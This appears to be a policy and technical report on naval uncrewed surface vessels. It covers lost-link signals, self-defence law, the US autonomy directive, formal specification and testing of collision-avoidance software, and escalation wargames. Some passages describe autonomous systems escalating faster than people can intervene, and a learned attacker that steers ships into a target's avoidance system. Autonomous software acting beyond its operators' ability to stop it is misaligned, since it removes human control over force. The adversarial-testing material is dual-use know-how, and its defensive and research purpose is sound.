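Whichever option the owner chooses, the craft can also announce that it has lost contact with its operator. Other crews will then know to keep their distance and not to expect an answer. But the signal helps a jammer, as a UAV's lost-link transponder code does, and a would-be captor can learn from it that nobody is watching. On balance, there is a strong case for announcing the loss near other ships but a weak one in empty water.

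Shugart proposes a way to tell the other side that a craft has "gone rogue", meaning it is no longer under effective control. This signal should be separate from the one for a lost link, because a USV that has lost contact with its operator but still follows the COLREGs is fairly safe to pass, while one with faulty steering software is not.

Losing control of an uncrewed craft can have serious political consequences even when its owner meant no harm. In 2026, Ukrainian attack drones strayed into Latvia during the war with Russia. Just Security reports that an incident in May led to the resignation of Latvia's defence minister and then, after the governing coalition collapsed, of the prime minister.

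### Acts that look like an attack

An armed craft has to be more careful than an unarmed one, because its crewed neighbours will judge its intent from what it does. INCSEA and CUES already discourage pointing weapons at other ships and launching objects towards them, and CUES adds illuminating them with fire-control radar. An armed uncrewed craft should follow these rules even where the agreements do not cover it. It should also avoid:

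- closing fast on a ship or aircraft, or turning suddenly towards it
- continuing towards it after a warning
- entering a warning zone that another force has announced

Biggerstaff explains that a warning zone does not entitle a force to shoot at everything inside it. But knowingly entering the zone despite repeated warnings is evidence of hostile intent.

Software can break these rules without anyone intending a threat. On some remotely controlled gun mounts, the camera and the gun turn together, so a program that follows a passing ship with the camera also aims the gun at it. A craft with this kind of mount needs a separate camera for watching other ships. The collision-avoidance program should also never turn the craft sharply towards a warship when another safe turn is available.

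### May it use force to protect itself?

When a crewed ship defends itself, it protects the people aboard. If a foreign boat attacks a USV, the only lives at risk may be those of the attackers.

The UN Charter bans force between states but preserves a right of self-defence against an "armed attack". Biggerstaff sees little doubt that destroying another state's military aircraft is normally a use of force, and he applies this to the Turkish drone, which had no one aboard. The same reasoning probably covers sinking a navy's USV, but towing one away undamaged is harder to classify.

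A use of force isn't necessarily an armed attack, however. The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force qualify and that a "mere frontier incident" does not. By this standard, the loss of one small uncrewed vessel would usually not qualify. But in 2003 the court said it could not rule out that mining a single military vessel might be enough.

The United States rejects the court's threshold. William Taft IV, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2004 that it would encourage states to carry out many small attacks in the hope that nobody could lawfully respond. That argument fits uncrewed craft well because rivals can easily harass them without killing anyone. But Taft and a later legal adviser, Harold Koh, both referred to *deadly* force when setting out the American position, and ramming an empty boat may not be deadly. Fletcher and colleagues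 add that officers, and "arguably" remote operators, keep the right to protect property aboard immune vessels, but they don't say how much force this allows.

The attacker's intent matters too. Some lawyers hold that an accident or mistake cannot be an armed attack, while others would include reckless conduct. Biggerstaff quotes the law professor Michael Schmitt on the Russian fighter that hit an American Reaper drone in 2023. Schmitt thought a reckless collision was arguably a use of force, but that this view was open to challenge.

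Force used in self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that nothing else would work, and no greater than it takes to end the attack. Necessity is the hardest condition for an uncrewed craft to meet, because its owner can usually move it away or send a ship. The United States recovered the glider in 2016 and all three Saildrones in 2022 without firing at anyone. Shooting down a missile that is about to hit a USV is much easier to justify than shooting at sailors who are towing one.

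The military case for allowing force starts with deterrence. Baker assumes that a state will keep using methods short of war as long as it can absorb the consequences, and an undefended USV is an easy target. A navy also cannot send a crewed escort with every craft, because the craft would then save it very little. The case is strongest when the USV carries weapons that captors could use.

One argument against using force to avoid capture is that navies buy many of these craft because they are expendable. If one killed a foreign sailor to avoid capture, a dispute over equipment would become one over a death. A rival could also provoke the craft into firing and release only the video of the shots. An operator watching through a camera may mistake a boathook for a weapon, or a rescue attempt for a seizure.

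One published policy on this question, the US directive, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must normally approve such a system before formal development and again before it enters service. Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels are exempt from this approval, provided that they attack only "materiel" (equipment, not people) and an operator can step in to stop them. Before 2023, the comparable exemption covered only installations and platforms with people on them.

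The directive limits the exemption for defending crewed platforms to urgent or mass attacks, but sets no such limit on the new exemption for defending uncrewed craft. The new exemption is only from senior review, so the weapons still have to comply with the law and the rules of engagement. It is unclear how the exemption applies when the target is a boat with sailors aboard, since the boat is equipment but the weapon could hardly sink it without hitting them.

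The exemption also requires an operator who can intervene. If the link fails, nobody can stop the weapon, so it should switch off. An earlier version of the policy expressly barred certain weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications. The 2023 text omits that sentence, but weapons that rely on the exemption still need supervision.

Short of war, there is a reasonable case for letting an uncrewed craft shoot down an incoming missile or attack drone under a person's supervision. There is very little case for letting it fire at people to avoid capture, and none for letting software make that decision. A siren or recorded warning is a safer way to resist. The directive also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which can include jammers. But jamming a nearby ship can endanger its navigation and lead its crew to expect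 an attack.

### Deliberate probing

CNAS uses the term "stimulative intelligence" for what a rival learns by provoking an uncrewed craft into reacting. Remotely piloted craft are exposed to this as well as autonomous ones, because their reactions reveal the operators' training and doctrine. A rival can also repeat each provocation while jamming the link, or learn from how the other side responds to a seizure. In August 2022, Iran learned from a seizure in the Gulf roughly how quickly the US Navy would respond to the loss of a cheap craft.

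This creates a conflict between safety and security. Other captains need to know that a USV will turn early and in the right direction. Random turns meant to confuse a rival would also confuse merchant ships. But a USV that always reacts at exactly one mile is easy to manipulate.

Owners can reduce the conflict by varying patrol times, routes and the point at which the craft starts an avoiding turn, provided that it always starts early enough. The direction of the turn and the minimum passing distance should not change. For example, a USV that must turn before another ship is one mile away could start each turn at a random distance between one and two miles. The rival would need many more runs to find the limit, and a merchant ship would still see an early turn in the expected direction.

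An owner can also reserve some reactions for wartime, as armed forces already do with certain radar settings, but the craft would then enter a war with behaviour it had rarely used at sea. Fast updates help too, and the US directive requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram weapon systems that use AI. Repeated probing is also a good reason to hand control to a person, who may recognise the pattern and choose not to react to another harmless approach.

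### One encounter, step by step

Suppose a seven-metre USV with a machine gun is patrolling 40 nautical miles off a rival's coast in peacetime. A foreign frigate approaches, and the nearest friendly ship is a destroyer 60 miles away.

The table is an illustration based on the sources in this section, not any navy's orders, and its times and distances are invented. The gun stays locked and pointed away from other vessels throughout.

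| Time | State | Trigger | What the craft may do by itself | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Patrol | No ship within 5 miles | Follow its route with its lights on at night | None |
| 0:10 | Contact | The frigate comes within 5 miles | Switch on AIS, start recording, alert the operator | **Yes:** whether to stay silent instead |
| 0:20 | Hailed | A radio call matches its position | Relay the call; play the recorded message if nobody answers | **Yes:** any further reply |
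| 0:50 | Shadowed | The frigate has stayed within 3 miles for half an hour | Hold course and speed | **Yes:** whether to withdraw |
| 1:30 | Blocked | The frigate's boats cut across its path twice | Avoid collisions, take the exit route, stop if there is no safe way out | **Yes:** whether to resume the patrol |
| 1:45 | Link lost | No contact with the operator for one minute | Signal the loss, keep avoiding collisions, head for the meeting point | **Yes, beforehand:** approval of the plan |
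| 2:00 | Seized | A line pulls it off course | Stop the propeller, send an alarm on any working channel, protect its data | **Yes:** any use of force, and any restart of the engine |
| After 2:00 | Recovery | The destroyer arrives | Stay stopped | **Yes:** what the destroyer demands and how close it goes |

In this case the jamming came first, so the alarm at 2:00 may never get through. The operator should therefore ask for the destroyer at 1:45, when the link fails with a foreign warship close by. At 25 knots, the destroyer reaches the area at about 4:10. If the boats are towing the USV towards the coast at 5 knots, they will have covered about 11 of the 28 miles to the territorial sea by then, and the destroyer can still catch them. If the frigate has lifted the USV aboard and left at 25 knots, it will have entered the territorial sea an hour before the destroyer arrives.

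## How can encounter behaviour be specified and tested?

"Stop if there is no safe way out" is a clear enough order for a sailor, but it needs numbers before someone testing a USV can tell from a recording whether the craft obeyed it. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules of the COLREGs have the same problem. Engineers therefore rewrite rules as formulas that a computer can check, then test the craft in as many encounters as they can, first in simulation and later on the water.

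### Turning a sentence into a formula

Much of this work uses temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic to things that change over time. It starts with statements that are true or false at any given moment, such as "the ship is within a mile". It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Three operators deal with time:

- G(a), "always a", is true if a holds now and at every later moment.
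- F(a), "eventually a", is true if a holds at some moment, now or later. Numbers set a time window, so F[0,60](a) means that a happens within 60 seconds.
- a U b, "a until b", is true if b eventually happens and a holds at every moment before it.

Take the rule "whenever a ship is on a collision course from starboard, turn clearly within T seconds and keep clear until it has passed". In temporal logic it becomes:

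G( collision course from starboard → ( F[0,T](clear turn) ∧ (safe distance U ship has passed) ) )

A program can check the record of an encounter second by second. Whenever another ship is approaching from starboard on a collision course, the program looks for a clear turn within the next T seconds and checks the distance between the vessels at every moment until the other ship has passed. Two laboratories using the same record and definitions will get the same result.

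Writing the formula also shows that the sentence assumes the ship will eventually pass, because "until" requires it. But a warship that turns to follow the USV may stay behind it for hours, and the USV would then break the rule however well it steered. Whoever writes the rule has to notice this and choose a weaker "until" that is also satisfied if the USV keeps a safe distance indefinitely.

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, do not wait for the ship to pass. They require the collision course to end by a deadline. With their numbers filled in, and times in seconds, the crossing rule is:

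G( lasting crossing → ( F[0,130](turn of at least 20° to starboard) ∧ F[60,200](¬collision course) ) )

A crossing is "lasting" if it would continue for 60 seconds with both vessels holding course and speed. This keeps the USV from reacting to a ship that points at it only briefly while turning.

### The numbers behind the words

Choosing each of these numbers means interpreting the COLREGs. In the crossing worked through earlier, the USV and the ship start 3 nautical miles apart and would collide in 12.7 minutes. Krasowski and Althoff's rule applies only when a collision is predicted within 420 seconds (7 minutes), so it takes effect almost six minutes into the encounter, when the ship is about 1.65 miles away. If the USV then uses all of its 130 seconds before turning, the ship is about 1.1 miles away when it turns. Ignoring the time the turn takes, a course change of exactly 20 degrees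 carries the USV past the ship at a distance of 0.2 miles, or about 370 metres.

Whether 370 metres is clear enough depends on the separation required. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* gives each vessel a protected circle with a radius of 900 metres and does not allow the circles to overlap, so the USV has failed by that standard.

The 20-degree turn may also be too small. *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) reports that court rulings put the smallest "readily apparent" turn at 35 degrees, and that common practice often requires at least 30. Courts have held ships partly to blame for collisions because they turned too little when meeting head-on. A USV could therefore satisfy the formula every time and still be found partly at fault for a collision. A 35-degree turn at the same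 late moment would increase the passing distance to about 0.34 miles.

Stricter numbers can create new problems. If the software recognises a crossing too late, the USV may still be making its normal turn when the situation becomes an emergency and the emergency rule takes over. Krasowski and Althoff tuned their values by hand to avoid this. They leave to future work a proof that a vessel can always satisfy the whole set of rules.

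### Rules for encounters, not only for traffic

The same notation can express how a navy might want its craft to behave when a foreign ship hails, blocks or grabs them. The examples below are illustrative and use invented numbers.

| Instruction | Formula | What someone has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Never point the gun at a ship | G(¬gun within 10° of a ship) | Which objects count as ships |
| Answer a hail | G(hail → F[0,30](reply)) | How the craft knows that the call is for it |
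| Leave or stop after being blocked twice | G(blocked twice → F[0,60](on exit route ∨ stopped)) | What separates blocking from bad seamanship |
| Announce a lost link | G(link lost → F[0,10](signal)) | How long a silence counts as a loss |
| Keep the propeller off once someone has a line on the craft | G((line attached ∧ ¬operator's order) → propeller off) | How the craft detects a line |

These formulas are shorter than the crossing rule, and a tester could check most of them easily. The difficulty is in the right-hand column. A program can measure the angle of a gun, but "blocked" is a judgement about another captain's purpose. The designer has to replace it with something observable, such as two turns towards the USV within ten minutes. A rival that guesses this definition can then block the USV in a way the definition doesn't cover.

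### Software that can choose only permitted moves

A formula can also control the craft while it is moving. Krasowski and Althoff used reinforcement learning to train a program that steers vessels, and added a check that removes forbidden moves before the program chooses one at each step. Each move is one of a few dozen combinations of turning and acceleration. When the vessel must give way, the check computes where each candidate turn would lead and keeps only those that are large enough and end the risk of collision.

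A separate emergency mode deals with ships that fail to do their part in avoiding a collision. It calculates every position the other ship could reach within three minutes, given limits on that ship's speed and acceleration. If any of these positions overlaps the USV's path, an emergency controller takes over and usually steers the USV behind the other ship.

The researchers generated 2,000 dangerous two-vessel encounters, trained the programs on 1,400 of them and tested them on the other 600. The table gives averages over ten trained copies of each program.

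| Program | Collisions | Rule violations per run | Reached its destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, no reward for obeying the rules | 3.13% | 2.65 | 86.8% |
| No check, but a reward for obeying the rules | 2.85% | 2.24 | 90.7% |
| Check added to these two after training | 0 | 0 | 44.0% and 47.6% |
| Check active during training and testing | 0 | 0 | 86.3% |

Rewarding the program for good behaviour helped only a little, whereas adding a check that forbade bad moves removed all violations. The check worked much better when the program had trained with it. If the check was added only after training, the program kept ending up in situations it had seldom practised.

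The absence of rule violations follows from the design, as long as the real vessel behaves like the model, but the absence of collisions was only observed in tests. Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that the emergency manoeuvres minimise risk, because the COLREGs do not define what minimising risk means. They also assumed only two vessels, open water and perfect knowledge of the other ship's position.

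### Searching for the worst case

Most randomly generated encounters are easy, so a tester learns little from them, and an average over them can be misleading. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, a conventionally trained vessel obeyed the rules in 95.7% of 10,000 random runs. But in 79% of the runs, no lasting encounter arose in which the vessel had to give way, so those runs counted as compliant automatically. In the remaining runs, it complied 78.3% of the time.

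The researchers then searched for encounters that would make the vessel break the rules. They used a form of temporal logic that shows whether the vessel meets a rule and by what margin. If a rule requires a turn of at least 20 degrees, a 26-degree turn passes by 6 degrees and a 15-degree turn fails by 5. A search program can make small changes to the other ship's movements and build on those that reduce the margin. In 10,000 encounters from such searches, the same vessel complied only 35.9% of the time when a rule applied.

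Training on these bad cases raised compliance to between 71.7% and 73.3% on the searched encounters and to about 90% on the random ones. It also made the vessels much more cautious, and they reached their destinations in about 45% of the random encounters, down from 75%. A navy might accept this for a survey craft, but a patrol vessel that fails to arrive in more than half of its runs would be of little use.

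*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes an automated search for the most likely ways in which prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, could allow a near mid-air collision. The search covered encounters involving two or three aircraft. The researchers also compared ACAS X with the older system it was to replace, and gave their results to the development team while it could still change the design.

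Another way to save effort is to filter encounters before running the full simulation. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021) uses a neural network to pick out those likely to be difficult. Most of the encounters it selected were difficult for the collision-avoidance program under test.

### Scoring an encounter

The results also need grading. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) argues for automatic evaluation because a large set of simulations is too much for people to watch. Counting collisions is the simplest method, but it scores a miss by ten metres the same as a miss by a mile.

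Woerner and colleagues instead give each vessel a score from 0 to 100% for every steering rule that applied, and a separate score for safety. The safety score combines the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) with the directions the vessels were pointing at that moment. Direction matters because crossing 400 metres ahead of a ship's bow is more dangerous than passing 400 metres behind its stern. A vessel can do well on one score and badly on the other, for example by making the correct turn too close to the other ship.

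The scores were developed partly because several researchers had claimed COLREGs compliance without saying how much of the rules they meant or how they had measured compliance. One program for head-on meetings correctly avoided turns to port but did not favour starboard turns large enough to be noticeable from the other vessel.

The scores make such claims comparable, but Woerner and colleagues let the certifier choose the pass mark and many of the settings. A navy that certifies its own USVs can therefore adopt a lenient standard, and a foreign captain would not know.

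### From a laboratory pool to the sea

Simulated ships go where the model sends them, while real ones also move with the waves. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, tested how much this matters with a one-metre model tug and a 2.6-metre model drillship in a laboratory pool. The tug used one of three methods to decide when to evade:

- a timer based on the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA)
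- a temporal-logic formula applied to a single predicted path for the other ship
- the same kind of formula applied to the whole region where the other ship would probably be

The researchers worked out that region by measuring how waves and other disturbances pushed a model in about 100 runs, then simulating thousands of possible paths. The tug turned away as soon as any position in the region would make the encounter dangerous.

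In head-on meetings with waves, the single-path formula led to three collisions in eight encounters, and the simpler timer led to one in ten. The method that used the whole region had no collisions in eight such encounters, or in its 32 other test encounters, which included crossings and still water. The numbers are small, but they show that a formula's reliability is limited by the accuracy of the prediction it uses.

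Tests on open water can produce larger numbers of encounters. *Multi-contact protocol-constrained collision avoidance for autonomous marine vehicles*, a thesis by Woerner, reports more than 6,150 encounters between pairs of vessels in ten complex scenarios, with up to five autonomous vessels taking part at once. Five vessels form ten pairs, so a single run can produce many encounters, but they are not independent evidence.

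Sea trials also reveal faults that have little to do with right of way. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat built by Saronic had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies hit the side of the stalled boat, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, in another Navy test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea boat when the BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain was thrown into the water, but he was rescued. A person familiar with the tests blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

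The simulations described above would probably have missed both accidents. Krasowski and Althoff started every vessel in their generated encounters at between 3 and 7 metres a second, so none was adrift or under tow. Both can happen in encounters with foreign forces, when a USV stops after losing its link or a crew tows one away.

### When the other ship does not cooperate

Most of this research assumes that the other ship is harmless, or at least law-abiding. In Krasowski and Althoff's generated encounters, the other ship sails an almost straight line and does not react. This covers a careless captain who fails to give way, but not one who turns to cut the USV off. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* searches for encounters in which the USV breaks the rules, but requires the other ship to obey them. That restriction makes sense for finding faults in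 the USV, because any violation is then clearly the USV's own, but it excludes most of what a hostile captain would do.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to a hostile encounter. A program steers two ships and learns how to make them collide with a third, which has a collision-avoidance system. The program can set up to five new waypoints for each attacking ship, with a limit on how sharply the ship turns at each one. It scores better for steering towards an interception and worse for abrupt changes of course, so the attackers' movements look fairly normal. The scoring does not reward giving way.

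After training, the program caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. Two versions that could not remember earlier moments in an encounter caused collisions in 58 and 54. The program had trained on these same situations, and the avoidance system was a simplified one with a known weakness, so the figures are weak evidence of how the software on a naval USV would perform. The method is more important than the score because it needs no access to the avoidance system's code. A navy could use it to test a supplier's product, and a rival could use it to plan an approach if it had captured a working craft or recorded enough of the craft's reactions to build a model.

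A navy could also adapt this search to blocking by rewarding the attacking ships for stopping the USV or pushing it off its route, rather than for hitting it. Feints would need another measure, such as how far the USV turns when a ship heads towards it for 20 seconds and then turns away.

The studies described here test steering, but none reports testing other kinds of interference, such as jamming the data link or giving the vessel false positions for other ships. False positions are a realistic threat. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both were in port in Odesa. A USV relying on such a track might turn to avoid a nonexistent ship, possibly into the path of a real one. A basic test would give the USV an AIS position that contradicts its radar and check which one it acts on.

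These studies also do not measure how human crews interpret the craft's behaviour. A turn can satisfy every formula and still alarm a warship's crew if it briefly points an armed USV at the bridge. The other crew judges whether the USV has hostile intent, and software alone cannot show the owner how that crew will react. Researchers could put naval officers in a bridge simulator, show them the same USV making different approaches, and record when they issued a warning, changed course or asked for permission to fire. Officers from the owner's navy would be the easiest to recruit but might be too familiar with the craft.

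### What officials require

Official rules set stricter requirements for dealing with hostile behaviour for weapons than for navigation. The 2023 US directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for realistic tests that the system works as expected against opponents who adapt and use practical countermeasures. A system that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from its operator. Developers must also repeat tests after changes to check that new software has not broken working safety features.

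The directive does not specify how many tests are enough or what failure rate is acceptable. It covers only weapon systems, so it does not require tests of how unarmed craft steer, even though poor steering can also start a crisis.

Civil oversight in the United States relies mostly on conversation between operators and local officials. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) tells port officers what to ask before someone tests or operates an uncrewed vessel. The operator should explain who controls the vessel and how, what happens if communications or propulsion fail, and how the vessel will comply with the COLREGs, especially on look-out, lights and manoeuvring. Port officers can warn other mariners, close an area to traffic, or restrict an operation until they have assessed the risk. The Coast Guard notes that there are no national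 test areas for these vessels yet.

This guidance is not binding, and it calls for an explanation of COLREGs compliance rather than a test score. It excludes public vessels, which are those a government owns, or charters and operates itself, for non-commercial purposes. The guidance would therefore normally cover a company testing its own prototype, but would stop applying to the craft once the navy took ownership.

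Standards for the AI inside navigation equipment are at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) asks IMO to develop standards for AI systems whose failure would endanger people, property or the environment, such as software that classifies objects on radar. It argues that existing IMO standards do not cover training data quality or model design, so certifiers must either refuse to approve such equipment or invent their own criteria. It also warns that an AI system can be very reliable in familiar conditions but fail when it encounters something missing from its training data, such as extreme weather or an unusual type of ship.

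The proposed standards would cover accuracy, human oversight, record-keeping and resistance to malicious interference, among other things. They would be a recommendation for equipment required by the main treaty on ship safety, which exempts warships. Navies might still benefit, because they buy some of the same radars and software as merchant shipping.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a USV fails in a fraction p of its encounters, and that the encounters are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

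(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For example, 300 encounters without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

| Encounters without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 (head-on meetings in waves, in the pool) | 31% |
| 49 (encounters that Krasowski and Althoff took from real traffic) | 6% |
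| 600 (their generated test encounters) | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials. Krasowski and Althoff ran ten trained copies of their program through each encounter, but repeating the same encounters does not provide ten times as much independent evidence.

To be confident that its systems fail in fewer than one in 10,000 close encounters, a navy needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. An uncrewed surface vessel that has two close encounters a day would take 41 years to accumulate that many, and a fleet of 30 would take about 500 days at the same rate. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters. Even with a failure rate of one in 10,000, the fleet would have a failure about every five and a half months.

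Simulation can supply large numbers of test encounters, but only of the kinds that someone thought to simulate, and the results are useful only if the simulator is accurate. Real traffic contains few difficult cases, and Krasowski and Althoff found only 49 in a month of ship-tracking data from three large sea areas off the United States. After a software update, 30,000 clean encounters with the old version do not prove that the new one is safe. An owner who updates a craft quickly to stop a rival from exploiting its predictable behaviour therefore loses some of the evidence that it is safe.

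The calculation also assumes that future encounters will resemble the tested ones. This is reasonable for merchant traffic, but a rival can choose how it approaches. An approach that makes a USV turn the wrong way might occur by chance once in 10,000 encounters and hardly affect the average, but a captain who has discovered it can repeat it every day. Searching for the worst case is a better defence against this than random trials, but it does not produce a failure rate. The 68 collisions in 100 that Sitorus and colleagues report measure how successful their attacker was, not how often such collisions would happen at sea. A search that finds no failures may also have missed some that a rival's search would find.

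## Do uncrewed craft make escalation more or less likely?

Tests can show how often a USV makes a bad turn, but the consequences depend on how the two governments react. Researchers disagree about whether using uncrewed craft calms those reactions or makes incidents more frequent.

The political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, argues that uncrewed craft encourage restraint:

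1. A government retaliates for an attack to prevent another one, to protect its reputation, or out of anger.
2. Losing a machine costs little, angers few people and is easier to keep quiet than a dead or captured crew.
3. A government that loses an uncrewed craft will therefore retaliate less than one that loses a crew.
4. That response largely determines whether a crisis grows, so uncrewed craft make escalation less likely.

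The opposing argument is that they increase the risk:

1. Governments send craft they can afford to lose to more places and take more chances with them.
2. Rivals attack such craft more readily because they expect little in return.
3. Incidents therefore become more common.
4. In some of them, software will react before anyone can stop it, or one side will misread what the craft is doing, so escalation becomes more likely.

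Both arguments can be partly right, because the number of crises is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one escalates. If removing the crews halves that chance but triples the number of incidents, crises become 50% more frequent. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the chance that a single incident escalates, and much less evidence is available on how many incidents to expect.

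### Seven wargames and a survey

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams. Each team played an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreck falls inside Katunia. Four teams learned the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator, a UAV. The other three learned it was an MC-12 whose crew of four died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

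All three MC-12 teams recommended military strikes, but no Predator team did. The Predator teams preferred protests, threats of sanctions, shows of force or flight routes further from the border. They joked about the loss, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of the MC-12 teams also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Only one Predator team was willing to send anyone to recover the wreck, and only if it was easy.

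Seven games are too few for firm statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If exactly three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be the three MC-12 teams.

The games could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the deaths. A survey of 158 US military officers separated them by varying the pilot's fate. The officers chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a harsher response for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, even when the pilot was rescued. Putting someone in danger therefore seems to lead to a harsher response even if nobody dies.

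These results are good evidence about how American officers first react to a deliberate attack by a known culprit, but weaker evidence about close encounters, which often involve a collision or seizure with disputed facts. The opponent in the games followed a script, so retaliation could not spiral. Military planners usually advise on retaliation rather than decide on it, and elected leaders may care more about public anger. A country with a handful of drones might react more strongly than the United States to losing one.

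The players' restraint also had limits. Several worried that ignoring the loss would invite further attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft. One Predator team planned to send fighters to escort later drones and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. That plan would put pilots back in danger and make it harder to stay calm after a second loss.

Two real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the jet was also more valuable and was Russia's second loss to Turkey within weeks, so the crew may not explain the whole difference in Russia's response.

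Lin-Greenberg's work also supports part of the opposing argument. Another wargame suggested that leaders shoot down a rival's drones more readily if they expect no retaliation. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) adds two reasons for restraint: drones gather intelligence that can help avert a conflict, and a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour. But in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg also says that countries are "increasing the range of situations" in which leaders will use military force. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the additional incidents outweigh the milder reactions to each one.

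### Adding software to the crisis

A person steers a Predator, so Lin-Greenberg's games provide little evidence about craft that act by themselves. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame that included such craft for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues. In the game, the autonomous systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

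To show resolve, the players in RAND's game changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is a poor signal in practice because, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, outsiders cannot directly observe a system's level of autonomy. A government that loosened its control over a fleet of USVs as a warning could increase the danger without its rival noticing the warning.

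One exploratory game can show that a chain of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. The concern about missed signals is probably weaker now, because software interprets speech and images far better than it did in 2020. The concern about speed remains, because faster software leaves people even less time to step in.

Horowitz focuses mainly on nuclear forces, and finds logical arguments both ways and no evidence yet to decide between them. Militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have good reasons not to hand dangerous decisions to unreliable software. The danger is greatest early on, when people trust a new system more than its performance justifies. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed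 its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

Horowitz expects accidents after this early period to make users too distrustful, until experience corrects their expectations. The US Navy has only just begun to deploy USVs with its carrier groups, so on this model its crews may be entering the overconfident stage. However, the accidents in its 2025 trials may have made them more careful.

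A more direct experiment would give every player the same collision and vary only whether a person or a program was steering. Existing studies offer suitable designs. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional US-China crisis to compare their behaviour with language models'. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games in which a Washington think tank, in early 2023, varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI.

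### What usually follows an incident at sea

War has rarely followed from a clash at sea alone. Bowers (2018) argues in *Escalation at Sea* that low-level trouble is normal where navies compete, but sustained escalation is unlikely. Between 1950 and 1984, American and Soviet ships and aircraft committed 422 acts that at least one side considered to go beyond peaceful operations. None led to war. South Korea counted 510 North Korean provocations at sea from 1954 to 2010, including 20 naval engagements. Even the sinking of the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* in 2010, which killed 46 sailors, did not lead to further fighting. The main exception Bowers finds in modern history is the War of Jenkins's Ear between Britain and Spain, which began in 1739.

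If governments can hold back after losing 46 sailors, they can probably do so after losing a USV. Because real governments have often held back even after people died, uncrewed craft also have less room to reduce escalation than the wargames suggest.

However, the absence of a war in this record does not rule out a substantial risk. If the 422 acts are treated as independent, the chance that any one of them would start a war could have been as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. At about 12 acts a year, that upper limit amounts to a risk of roughly 8% a year. The superpowers also had an unusually strong reason for restraint, since a war at sea could have spread to Europe and become nuclear.

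Sometimes a government is ready to escalate and an incident gives it an occasion to do so. In August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked them. Historians now think this attack never happened. The United States bombed North Vietnam the next day, and Congress soon authorised wider military action. The United States was already involved in the conflict, so the false report did not cause the war by itself.

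Bowers gives several reasons why the sea damps escalation. They concern crewed ships, and some apply less well to uncrewed craft.

| Why clashes at sea stay limited | Does this hold for uncrewed craft? |
|---|---|
| Events at sea seldom affect people on land | Mostly, unless a stray craft reaches a coast |
| A ship can withdraw without giving up territory | Yes, if its operator or software can recognise when to leave |
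| Reinforcements take time to arrive | Less so, if many cheap craft are already spread across the area |
| It takes time to establish who did what | Yes for unmarked craft, but live video can put pressure on leaders sooner |
| Only a few senior officers can start a fight | Only if the owner strictly controls who can change the software and its settings |
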